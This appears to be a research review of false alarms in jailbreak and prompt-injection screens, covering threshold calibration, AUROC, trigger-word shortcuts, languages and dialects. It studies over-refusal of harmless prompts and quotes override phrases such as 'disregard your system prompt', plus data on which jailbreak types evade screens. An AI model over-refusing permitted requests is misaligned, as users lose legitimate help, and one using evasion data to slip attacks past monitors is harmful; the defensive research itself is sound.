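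Calibrating on Dolly predates this study. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduced MTK, also took its benign prompts from Dolly in tests with 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget.

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested whether the gap came from the number of calibration examples. ToxicChat had about 1,000 calibration prompts, so they recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat subsets of the same size as the Dolly set. The FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, which rules out the number of examples as the cause. They also removed WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers, in case the false alarms were really attacks, and the rates hardly changed. When they moved thresholds between ToxicChat and WildChat, the FPRs were closer to the budget than with thresholds from Dolly, but did not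 match it exactly. Real prompts from one service may therefore be a better calibration set for another service than curated instructions are, but this evidence comes from only one pair of collections.

The marker check would not catch a harmful request in plain language, and WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically, so some of the flags in WildChat may be correct. The language models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and some of the detectors are adaptations of the published versions, so the exact rates may not apply to a current commercial screen. Like other tests of launch mismatch, the experiment does not estimate how quickly a good threshold goes out of date.

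In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap in a separate test of GradSafe. They applied it to whole conversations, scoring the user's messages in windows of three and keeping the highest score. A threshold that flagged 8.74% of synthetic benign conversations flagged 90.85% of conversations from WildChat.

That comparison is less controlled. The threshold was the one with the best F1 on the synthetic test, not a quantile of benign scores. There were only 183 synthetic conversations, mostly two messages long and about topics such as cooking and travel. The WildChat conversations were longer, so they had more windows in which one high score could trigger a flag, and a manual check found jailbreak templates in some of them. The number of windows alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because a version that scored each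 conversation once, as a single text, went from 15.30% to 90.65%.

### The price of recalibrating

Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the FPR back to about 5% in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. For most detectors this meant raising the threshold, which let more attacks through. The linear probe's average detection rate across twelve types of jailbreak fell on all four models:

| Model | Threshold from Dolly | Threshold from ToxicChat |
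|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% |

On Llama-2, the probe would raise about 1,980 false alarms per 10,000 benign ToxicChat prompts with the Dolly threshold and about 400 after recalibration. Recalibration would also increase the number of missed attacks from 46 to 295 out of 1,000 spread evenly over the twelve types.

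Before recalibration, the probe caught 95.4% of attacks but also flagged almost 20% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. The 5% FPR came from testing on Dolly, so the lower detection rate after recalibration does not mean the detector was damaged. An operator can still decide that the extra detection is worth the false alarms, but should make that choice knowing the real FPR.

Recalibration can also improve detection. With the Dolly threshold, HiddenDetect on Mistral was below its false-alarm budget, so recalibration lowered the threshold and raised the detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%. That rate is still very poor, but the increase shows that an unrepresentative calibration set can make a screen too lenient as well as too strict.

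The averages hide large differences between attacks. With a threshold set on real prompts, MTK on Llama-3 caught 95.6% of AutoDAN attacks but 0.2% of SAA attacks, which put a harmful request in a fixed template and add an optimised string of characters. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The SAA scores were packed into a narrow band just below the threshold. With 200 calibration prompts, either FPR could arise by chance, so the random choice of prompts could determine whether the screen catches nearly all of these attacks or very few.

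Changing the reference prompts can help detect a missed attack, but with a similar trade-off. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks, resetting the threshold each time to stay within the budget. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA, and average detection of the other types fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

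### What AUROC leaves out

Papers on detectors often summarise performance with AUROC. Besides measuring how well a detector ranks attacks above benign inputs, it equals the average detection rate over all possible FPRs, from 0% to 100%:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df

Here TPR(f) is the detection rate when the threshold gives an FPR of f. FPRs from 0% to 5% get only a twentieth of the weight in this average. A detector that caught no attacks at FPRs up to 5% and every attack at higher FPRs would have an AUROC of 95%, but it would be useless to an operator who can accept an FPR of at most 5%.

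MTK's result for SAA on Llama-2 is close to this extreme, with an AUROC of 94.2% and a detection rate of 11.4%. If benign and attack scores followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would give a detection rate of about 72% at a 5% FPR. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) makes a similar criticism of AUROC as a measure of attacks that reveal whether a model was trained on a particular record. More than half of the AUROC comes from FPRs above 50%, which are irrelevant in practice, so the paper recommends reporting the detection rate at a fixed low FPR.

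AUROC is also a poor indicator of a shift, because it depends on how the scores rank and not on the threshold. Suppose that benign scores follow a standard normal distribution, that attack scores have the same spread but a mean of 3, and that the threshold flags 5% of benign inputs. If a shift raises the benign scores by one standard deviation, the FPR rises from 5% to 26%, but the AUROC only falls from about 98% to 92%, which many readers would still consider excellent. If the attack scores also rose by one standard deviation, the AUROC would not change, even though the FPR would still rise to 26%.

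In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the prompts, probe and threshold fixed and updated the language model whose activations the probe used. Across 18 cases, AUROC moved by no more than 0.58 percentage points, but in the worst case the false positive rate (FPR) rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Here the model changed rather than the traffic, but an operator who checked only AUROC would miss the false alarms in either situation.

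Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the realized false positive rate (FPR) on traffic like that of the deployed system, together with the detection rate for each type of attack at a stated FPR budget. They prefer a 1% budget for deployment. When thresholds were set on real prompts at that level, none of the four model-internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 caught 17.4%, even though it had the highest average AUROC in the comparison (96.2%).

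## Classifiers that learn surface cues

Resetting a threshold works best when harmless inputs score only a little above it, and much less well when they score as high as attacks, as they often do with trained classifiers. Researchers mainly attribute this over-defense to shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on features that predict its training labels but are not the reason for them.

### How a cue gets into the score

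Training adjusts a classifier's scores to match the labels "benign" and "attack", but the labels don't include the reason a text is an attack. If many attacks in the data contain the word "ignore" and few harmless examples do, the word predicts the label well and is easy to learn. Misclassifying the few harmless examples that contain it adds little to the total training error. Other features can become cues in the same way, including an opening that sounds like an instruction, a position late in the prompt, a format such as JSON, or the script of a language.

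The arithmetic is easiest to see in a simple classifier. One of the detectors that Shire and Kim trained for their benchmark, PIDS-Bench, is a logistic regression on TF-IDF values. These are numbers that grow with how often a word or word pair appears in a text and shrink with how many training texts contain it. The score is:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)])

Each x is a TF-IDF value, each w is a learned weight, and b is a constant. The weights for "disregard" and "system" are 5.18 and 5.11. Suppose the other terms for a message sum to −2, which gives a score of 0.12. If both words appear, each with a TF-IDF value of 0.3, they add about 3.1 and raise the score to 0.75, regardless of the writer's intent.

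A request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky scored 0.717, and a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.850. Terms associated with overriding instructions are common in harmless discussions of security. At least one appeared in 22.7% of 872 such prompts from public collections.

A neural network can take context into account, but it doesn't necessarily learn to during training. Because their neural detectors make similar errors, Shire and Kim suspect that the detectors rely on similar cues.

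A cue can also be anything that identifies the source of a text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets, of which six contain only attacks and five only benign text. The Enron email collection is one of the benign ones, so a classifier can get every email in it right by recognising Enron emails. To test for this, Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets except one and ran it on the one left out. The probe flagged 0.8% of Enron test emails when its training data included Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not. The two figures come from different samples of emails, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. On the other four benign collections, the probe flagged between 0.4% and 7.6% when it had not trained on them, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of text.

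Fomin also split the language model's activations into more interpretable features and examined the 50 that a classifier weighted most heavily. Fourteen of them lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when one particular dataset was left out of training. Removing these features hardly changed the classifier's performance, because others contained much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the removed features cause the errors. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, failed to close the gap.

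### Benign prompts with trigger words

The best-known test of over-defense is NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts. To build it, Li and Liu (2024, *InjecGuard*) ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, which left 113 trigger words. The language model then wrote 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three, and Li and Liu checked them by hand. About a quarter of the prompts are multilingual.

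Li, Liu and colleagues tested existing detectors on NotInject, on other benign prompts from two public benchmarks, and on attacks. They report accuracies, which the table converts into the share of prompts flagged. PIGuard is their own detector, which they called InjecGuard until they published the final version of their paper, *PIGuard* (2025).

| Detector | Other benign prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks flagged |
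|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The three detectors with the highest false-alarm rates on NotInject also flagged most of the other benign prompts, so their results are weak evidence of an effect from trigger words. ProtectAI v2 is a clearer case because it flagged 13.8% of the other benign prompts, but 23.9% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 54.0% of those with three. In the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", it gave "ignore" far more attention than the rest of the sentence.

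A classifier can have a low false-alarm rate on NotInject and still be a poor injection detector. Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms but missed more than 70% of the attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports NotInject rates for newer safety classifiers. Granite's rate rises from 1.77% on prompts with one trigger word to 10.62% on prompts with three, while WildGuard and Qwen3Guard stay below 4% and two others flag nothing. These are general safety classifiers, and their NotInject rates alone don't measure how many injections they would catch.

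*Confidently Wrong* sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of a collection of ordinary benign prompts, then applies the same threshold to NotInject. ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of the NotInject prompts, and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13%. A general language model used as a detector flagged only 2.9%, so over-defense on this scale isn't inevitable.

### Retraining on harmless uses of the same words

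PIGuard's training method starts by finding the words a classifier has wrongly learned to treat as attacks. After ordinary training, Li and Liu feed the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flags is biased. A language model then writes 1,000 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these tokens. Li and Liu add the sentences to the training data and train a new classifier from scratch.

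Retraining the classifier from scratch with the new data reduced the share of NotInject prompts flagged from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Fine-tuning the existing classifier on the new data only reduced the NotInject rate to 31.9%, apparently because the shortcut it had already learned was hard to remove.

An earlier step in the same project accidentally shows how a shortcut forms. Li and Liu had added 435 attacks in 17 formats that were rare in their data, including emails, JSON and log files, to a training set of more than 70,000 examples. This raised detection from 70.2% to 76.0%, but it also raised the false-positive rate on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%.

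Adding more generated sentences reduced false alarms but also made the classifier miss more attacks. With 500 generated sentences, it flagged 25.4% of NotInject and caught 80.6% of attacks. With 2,000, it flagged 7.4% of NotInject and caught 71.1% of attacks.

The NotInject result probably also overstates the gain for real traffic. Li and Liu didn't train on NotInject, but they used the same language model and the same generation prompt to write both the test sentences and the corrective ones. On a separate set of difficult benign prompts, the method reduced the false-alarm rate from 12.1% to 8.9%, a much smaller improvement.

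### Security questions from public collections

PIDS-Bench tests whether over-defense also appears on harmless prompts that nobody wrote to trigger it. Shire and Kim selected 872 prompts from three public collections by subject, such as security, system prompts or prompt design. They wrote another 600 to closely resemble attacks, in categories such as attack analysis, policy discussion and harmless role-play. A second annotator reviewed 200 of the prompts without seeing the first annotator's judgements, and the two agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases.

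Shire and Kim trained three of the seven detectors (the TF-IDF model and two neural networks, DistilBERT and DeBERTa). The other four are public models run at their default thresholds. The table gives F1 on the benchmark's ordinary test data and the FPR on the two kinds of difficult benign prompt.

| Detector | F1 | FPR, public collections | FPR, specially written |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF model | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
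| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The first three detectors have an advantage on F1 because their training data came from the same benchmark as the prompts used to measure it. DeBERTa had a high F1 and many false alarms, but it flagged only 1.2% of the ordinary benign prompts that count towards F1.

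The ranking also depends on who wrote the prompts. ProtectAI v2 has the lowest false positive rate on the public prompts but a high one on the specially written set, and Llama Guard has the opposite pattern. An operator who compared screens on only one of these sets could easily choose the wrong screen.

Shire and Kim also tried a list of suspicious phrases with no machine learning. On the ordinary test data, it flagged no benign prompts and only 3.5% of attacks, but it flagged 22.9% of the difficult benign prompts. Part of the problem is therefore that security discussions share vocabulary with attacks, which any detector has to deal with.

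Another test changed the subject, using 250 benign texts from each of four fields. The TF-IDF model flagged 25.2% of the legal texts, which came from European Court of Human Rights cases, but no more than 1.2% of the medical, financial or programming texts. Legal writing may use more of the words with high weights, such as "guidelines" and "directives", but Shire and Kim did not test this. DistilBERT flagged almost the same share of legal texts on average, 25.4%, but the rate varied widely between training runs. On programming texts, it raised few false alarms but caught only 43.5% of attacks.

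For the format test, Shire and Kim rewrote 333 difficult benign prompts in three ways. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them when they were wrapped in JSON, 79.6% when they were surrounded by extra text, and 91.8% when they were preceded by text resembling a system prompt. In the original format, it had flagged about 38% of the full set these prompts came from. The new formats roughly doubled a false-positive rate that was already high, but the test doesn't show how they would affect ordinary prompts, such as a recipe or travel question. The system-prompt result is the most debatable, because some operators might want to flag a user's message that imitates a system prompt.

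### Why moving the threshold was not enough

DeBERTa's scores for the difficult benign prompts fall into two groups. In one training run, 62.8% scored 0.1 or lower and 32.1% scored 0.9 or higher, with very few in between. The prompts in the upper group score in the same range as real attacks, so a threshold high enough to let them through also lets attacks through.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors five times each, with different random starting points, and tested thresholds from 0 to 1 on each run. No threshold in any run kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while keeping the FPR on the public prompts at 10% or lower. With F1 held at 0.95, the lowest average FPR was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the TF-IDF model and 27.7% for DistilBERT. A 10% limit is lenient for a screen that blocks inputs, and a more realistic one would be harder to meet.

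The best threshold for DeBERTa on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across runs, although F1 barely changed. Few scores fell in the middle, so almost any threshold there separated the inputs the same way. Rescaling the scores to make them better estimates of probability didn't help either, because it leaves their order unchanged.

### Hard examples that fixed only one test

An obvious remedy is to train on harmless prompts that look like attacks. Shire and Kim wrote 419 of these, kept them separate from all the test prompts, and retrained both neural detectors. The effect depended almost entirely on where the test prompts came from:

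| Detector and test set | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, specially written | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, specially written | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The drop in the last row is not statistically reliable over five runs. Using between 100 and 419 of the new examples did not consistently change the FPR on the public prompts.

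The most likely explanation is that the new training examples resemble the specially written test prompts. A network can reduce its training error by learning that prompts in this style are harmless, while still treating the same words as suspicious everywhere else. This would be another shortcut, like recognising Enron emails. It is also a reason for caution about PIGuard's result on NotInject, where the corrective sentences and the test sentences have the same origin.

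Shire and Kim did not test hard examples drawn from the public collections themselves, so their result doesn't rule out the method. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) reports that training on data generated for particular contexts greatly reduced both missed attacks and false alarms on its own tests, and that the detector also did well on outside benchmarks. The source of the examples may well matter more than their number, but no direct comparison has yet settled the question.

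### Shortcuts from training the model itself

Some developers fine-tune the language model to resist injections, as well as or instead of using a separate screen. A wrongly refused request is then overrefusal, but the training data have the same regularities. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 and Mistral models. They state the condition for a shortcut as:

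I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

Here φ(x) is a surface feature of the prompt, z is the prompt's label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When the feature carries much more information about the label than the intent does, a classifier can succeed in training by using the feature alone.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of position by putting two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. On a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama 3 with StruQ failed to give a usable answer to 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. For Mistral with SecAlign, the figures were 1.1% and 89.6%. They attribute the difference to training data in which the attack usually comes last.

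The Llama result may partly reflect intended behaviour rather than a position shortcut. The prompt template put the second question in a separate field labelled as input, and StruQ trains models to give instruction fields priority over data fields. The Mistral template had no separate field, so its results are better evidence of a shortcut. For both models, "refusal" includes any response without a recognisable answer, such as one that stops early.

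The evidence on trigger words comes mostly from Li and colleagues, who tested five separate screens on the NotInject prompts with three trigger words, then deleted those words and ran the screens again. The share of prompts flagged fell from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI v2 and from 11.5% to 1.7% for Prompt Guard 2. Deepset's rate barely changed, from 87.6% to 86.7%, so its false alarms must have other causes. LakeraGuard's rate fell from 58.5% to 47.7%, but Li and Liu had found a rate of only about 20% on the same prompts. The commercial product or its settings may have changed between the two tests.

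The fine-tuned models were much less sensitive to these words. When asked to classify the NotInject prompts, they wrongly labelled between 0% and 15.9% as injections. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 50% from a single trigger word, doesn't match these models' results. It also doesn't match the test's design, because every prompt contained three trigger words.

The paper's claim about unfamiliar topics has the weakest support. Average accuracy on three academic benchmarks fell after fine-tuning, for example from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign, but the comparison has no matching set of familiar topics, so fine-tuning could have lowered accuracy on all topics. Three of the four averages for fine-tuned models also match those from the two-question test, which suggests that they may include the position effect.

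### How much of this is distribution shift

A wrongly learned cue causes false alarms even if traffic never changes, and shift affects how often that cue appears. Suppose DeBERTa's FPR is 31.4% on security-related prompts and 1.2% on the rest. By the weighted sum given earlier, its overall FPR would be about 1.5% for an assistant whose benign traffic is 1% security-related and about 13% for a security-training chatbot where that share is 40%.

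The studies differ in how well they isolate the effect of a shift. NotInject and the specially written prompts contain the cues by design, so those tests measure how a screen responds to a cue, not how often it encounters one. The legal texts and the Enron emails are closer to a real mismatch at launch because nobody chose them for their resemblance to attacks. The Enron result is particularly useful for isolating the shift because the FPR was low when the training data included emails from the same source.

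Shire and Kim tried to separate the effect of a prompt's structure from that of its source in their public prompts. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of prompts with an explicit instruction-like structure, such as a request to act as some character, and 24.7% of the others. The source still mattered after they accounted for this structure. The false positive rate was 37.0% for prompts from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations that contributed nothing to the benign training data, and 4.7% for prompts from Dolly, which contributed paraphrased examples. Unfamiliarity could plausibly explain the difference, but the collections differ in other ways, and only 68 of the prompts came from Dolly.

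None of these stress tests estimates the false-positive rate on live traffic, and results for the same screen vary widely between test sets. Prompt Guard 2 flagged about 15% of the difficult benign prompts in PIDS-Bench, but only 0.4% of the benign text in Fomin's datasets. For ProtectAI v2, the figures were 21.6% and 4.2%.

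## New languages and dialects

An input screen can learn to associate a language or script with harm, just as it can with a trigger word. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report by the company Astroware AI on its open input screen, describes an example. In early tests, the screen missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. In one early design, the training data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-certainty.

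### How a language can raise a benign score

A new language can also cause false alarms even when the screening system has not learned to treat its script as a sign of an attack. For instance, a perplexity filter may flag text in a rare language because the filter's language model predicts the words badly.

Tokenizers usually split words from less common languages into more pieces, so the same message takes up more tokens. This can cause more false alarms in screens that read a long input in fixed-size windows and flag all of it if any window scores too high. HaloGuard has a mode like this, in which 1,024-token windows can start 512 tokens apart. At that setting, a 1,000-token English document fits in one window, but a 3,000-token translation needs five. If each window had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the document would rise from 2% to nearly 10%. The real increase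 would be smaller, because a screen tends to make the same errors on overlapping windows.

A screen may also represent the new language poorly. Multilingual models tend to place related languages close together in their internal feature space, which lets a classifier trained on one language work on its neighbours. Bansal and Mishra (2025) used this in *CREST* to build a screen for 100 languages. They sorted the languages into eight clusters by their average position in the model XLM-R, then trained the screen on 13 widely used languages drawn from all the clusters. Languages with no close relatives and little text in the multilingual model's training data benefit least from this method. Harmful and harmless prompts in such a language are harder to separate, which can cause false alarms, missed harm or both. Bansal and Mishra report F1, which combines the two kinds of error, so their results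 don't show which is more common.

Translated training data can add further cues. HaloGuard's developers noticed that translation models turn slang and terse requests into clean, formal prose, which a classifier can learn to associate with a label. Some models also refused to translate harmful prompts, and one refusal in Swahili ended up in the data labeled harmless.

### What balanced training data achieved in HaloGuard

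To remove the script cue, the developers included both harmful and harmless prompts in every language. For each narrow type of harm, they generated a harmful prompt and a harmless one on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary. A prompt about arson, for example, might be paired with one about how investigators detect accelerants. They then translated both into 46 languages, with instructions to keep the original tone.

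Automatic checks removed refusals, repetitive output and translations that softened a harmful request. The developers turned off the check for softened requests in Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba because, in an Amharic trial, it had rejected 29 of 30 translations that had passed other accuracy checks. They also limited how much data each language could contribute. Without these limits, translated harmless prompts had grown to about 66% of the data, and the screen missed more harmful prompts in English.

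The table gives results for both model sizes, 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. The miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that the screen lets through.

| Language group | FPR, 0.8B | Miss rate, 0.8B | FPR, 4B | Miss rate, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
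| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The developers call the fix "only partial" and say it reduced false alarms caused by script. They don't give the earlier design's false-positive rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

They also make the remaining problem look more general than it is. They compare the smaller model's FPRs with its 4.3% on a separate set of English benchmarks, and conclude that it does much worse on every language group than on English. On this test, the same model flags 22.1% of harmless English prompts. Its FPRs for the East Asian and Arabic-script groups are about the same as that, and its FPR for the European group is lower. A general link between non-Latin script and the unsafe label would also have raised the rates for Chinese and Arabic, so most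 of that link seems to be gone.

The Indic row probably covers only Hindi, and the Southeast Asian row only Thai. The report's averages match those for the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a largely translated benchmark that includes no other languages from these groups. The results therefore provide little evidence about Bengali, Tamil or Vietnamese.

The scores must separate harmful from harmless prompts less well in these two groups, because the screen misses more harm there, whereas a cue that only raised every score would make it miss less. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until the smaller model's Indic FPR fell to the English 22.1% would make it miss about 37% of harmful prompts.

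The developers attribute the high FPRs of these two groups to thin coverage, stating that they have the smallest shares of harmful training examples, at 28.7% and 30.1%. But the developers' own figures show smaller shares for the East Asian group (25.4%) and the European group (26.7%), both of which have far lower FPRs. Harmless examples make up about 70% of the data in the two high-FPR groups, so a shortage of them is not a good explanation either. The base model may understand these languages less well, or the translations may be worse, but the report doesn't test either possibility.

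### Screens that miss harm instead

Other studies mostly find the opposite problem, that screens miss more unsafe prompts in languages other than English. In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate English prompts into nine Southeast Asian languages, including Thai, Khmer and Burmese. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 caught 58.8% of unsafe prompts in English and 49.6% in the other languages. OpenAI's moderation service caught 59.7% in English and 29.4% in the others. The paper doesn't report false positive rates, but its precision figures imply that neither screen flagged more than about 3% of harmless prompts across all ten languages.

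The smaller Llama Guard 3 caught about 45% of unsafe prompts both in English and in the other languages. Its precision of 36% implies that it also flagged about 46% of harmless prompts. It therefore did no better than guessing, and its false alarms can't be attributed to the new languages.

Shan and colleagues' screen caught 97% of unsafe prompts, with an implied FPR of about 0.6%. However, they trained it on a small part of the same benchmark, where all the harmless prompts come from one collection and all the harmful ones from others. The screen may partly have learned to recognise the collections, like the probe that recognised Enron emails.

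In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract rules from 17 regulatory documents and to write prompts directly in 13 language settings, such as Arabic, Korean and Canadian French, rather than translate them. On the simplest prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model caught 44% of violations and flagged 6% of harmless prompts. When the prompts were worded like professional or bureaucratic inquiries, it caught 4% of violations and flagged almost no harmless prompts. It may have missed violations partly because a general screen isn't built to enforce every local rule.

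Zhao and colleagues gave their own screen, BabelGuard-7B, the relevant rule along with each prompt. It caught 99% of violations in the simplest prompts with an FPR of 6%, and its F1 was between 0.95 and 0.99 in every language setting. The FPR rose to 19% on harder harmless prompts, which mention prohibited practices for a legitimate purpose. They give no FPR by language, and their benchmark includes neither Hindi nor Thai, so it can't confirm or contradict HaloGuard's weakest results.

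A screen can also miss nearly all harmful prompts. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the screen ShieldGemma flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo.

### How one threshold produces both errors

Suppose harmless English prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives an FPR of 5%. The table shows the effect of the same threshold in three other languages whose scores have the same spread but different averages.

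| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 3 | 5% | 91% |
| All scores higher | 1 | 4 | 26% | 99% |
| All scores lower | −1 | 2 | 0.4% | 64% |
| Scores closer together | 1 | 2 | 26% | 64% |

If 90% of benign traffic is in English and a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring language make up 5% each, the overall FPR is 5.8%. An operator who looked only at that figure would see a screen close to its budget. But speakers of the higher-scoring language would be falsely flagged about five times as often as English speakers, while speakers of the lower-scoring language would almost never be falsely flagged but would have much less protection.

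Separate thresholds would restore the English rates for both languages. They would not help much where the scores of benign and harmful prompts are closer together, because a threshold that brought the FPR back to 5% would catch only 26% of harmful prompts. HaloGuard's results for the Indic and Southeast Asian groups look more like this case.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, suggest comparing false alarms and missed harm across languages. If languages with more false alarms have less missed harm, where their scores fall relative to the threshold explains much of the difference. They also warn that a screen can appear to treat a language fairly because it recognises so little of the language that it rarely flags anything. A false-positive rate of 0.4% may therefore be a sign that the screen is missing harm in that language.

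The available studies suggest that, roughly, screens miss more harm when they have learned to recognise it mainly in English and give unfamiliar text a low score. They raise more false alarms when the score measures unfamiliarity or when training linked a language to harm. Both errors seem to increase when the screen processes the language poorly and the threshold is set to favour catching harm.

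### Separating language from other causes

Testing in another language often also changes the content, style and quality of the writing. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used 1,220 labelled steps from recorded tasks to study guards that check each action an AI agent proposes. To change little besides the language, they translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the actions, tool outputs and labels unchanged.

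The FPR of Nemotron 3.5, a 30-billion-parameter model, rose by 4.7 percentage points in German and 5.0 in Amharic but barely rose in French. A 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model lost 7.4 points of detection in Amharic, with little change in its FPR. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, and every significant loss of detection was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion. Exceptions included ShieldAgent, whose FPR fell in all five languages.

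Rewording the requests in English changed the guards' decisions less than translation did, so wording alone doesn't explain the results. Many of the changed decisions occurred at steps where the agent's notes repeated the original request in English. The guards may have reacted to the mismatch between the notes and the translated request. A real Turkish user's request could cause the same mismatch if the agent writes its notes in English.

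The strongest models changed by no more than about one point. But Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same decisions when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request, so its stability doesn't show that it understood the translations.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates the causes statistically. The study covers 61 configurations of AI models, 315 prompts from a jailbreak benchmark and ten languages. It models the probability of a safe response as:

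P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's general difficulty, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. α sets how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability.

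Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so poor translation is not the main reason why particular prompts become harder in particular languages. Mistranslation did produce some of the most extreme cases, including one in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers who checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems or worse in 11% of them.

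Translation errors can also distort tests of input screens. If a harmful prompt is mistranslated as a question about warming a car, a screen that lets it through is right, but the test counts the decision as missed harm. A mistranslation can also make a harmless prompt look dangerous, so that a correct flag counts as a false alarm. Machine-translated tests are likely to underrepresent slang and mixed languages, so a low false-positive rate on them may not hold for real users.

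Zhang and colleagues also found that 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, although 16 of these were versions of one model family, Grok. This is a good reason to doubt that less common languages are always less safe. The study doesn't estimate false alarms, though, because it measures how models respond to harmful prompts, not how separate screens treat harmless ones.

### Dialects

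Earlier research found that toxicity filters treated dialects of English very differently. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Part of the bias therefore came from the labels, and more data labelled in the same way would not have removed it.

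Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in 2019 in classifiers trained on five different Twitter datasets. In a 2021 test called HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues gave four models harmless sentences in which people used reclaimed slurs about their own group. The models wrongly flagged about 60% to 82% of these sentences, but classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

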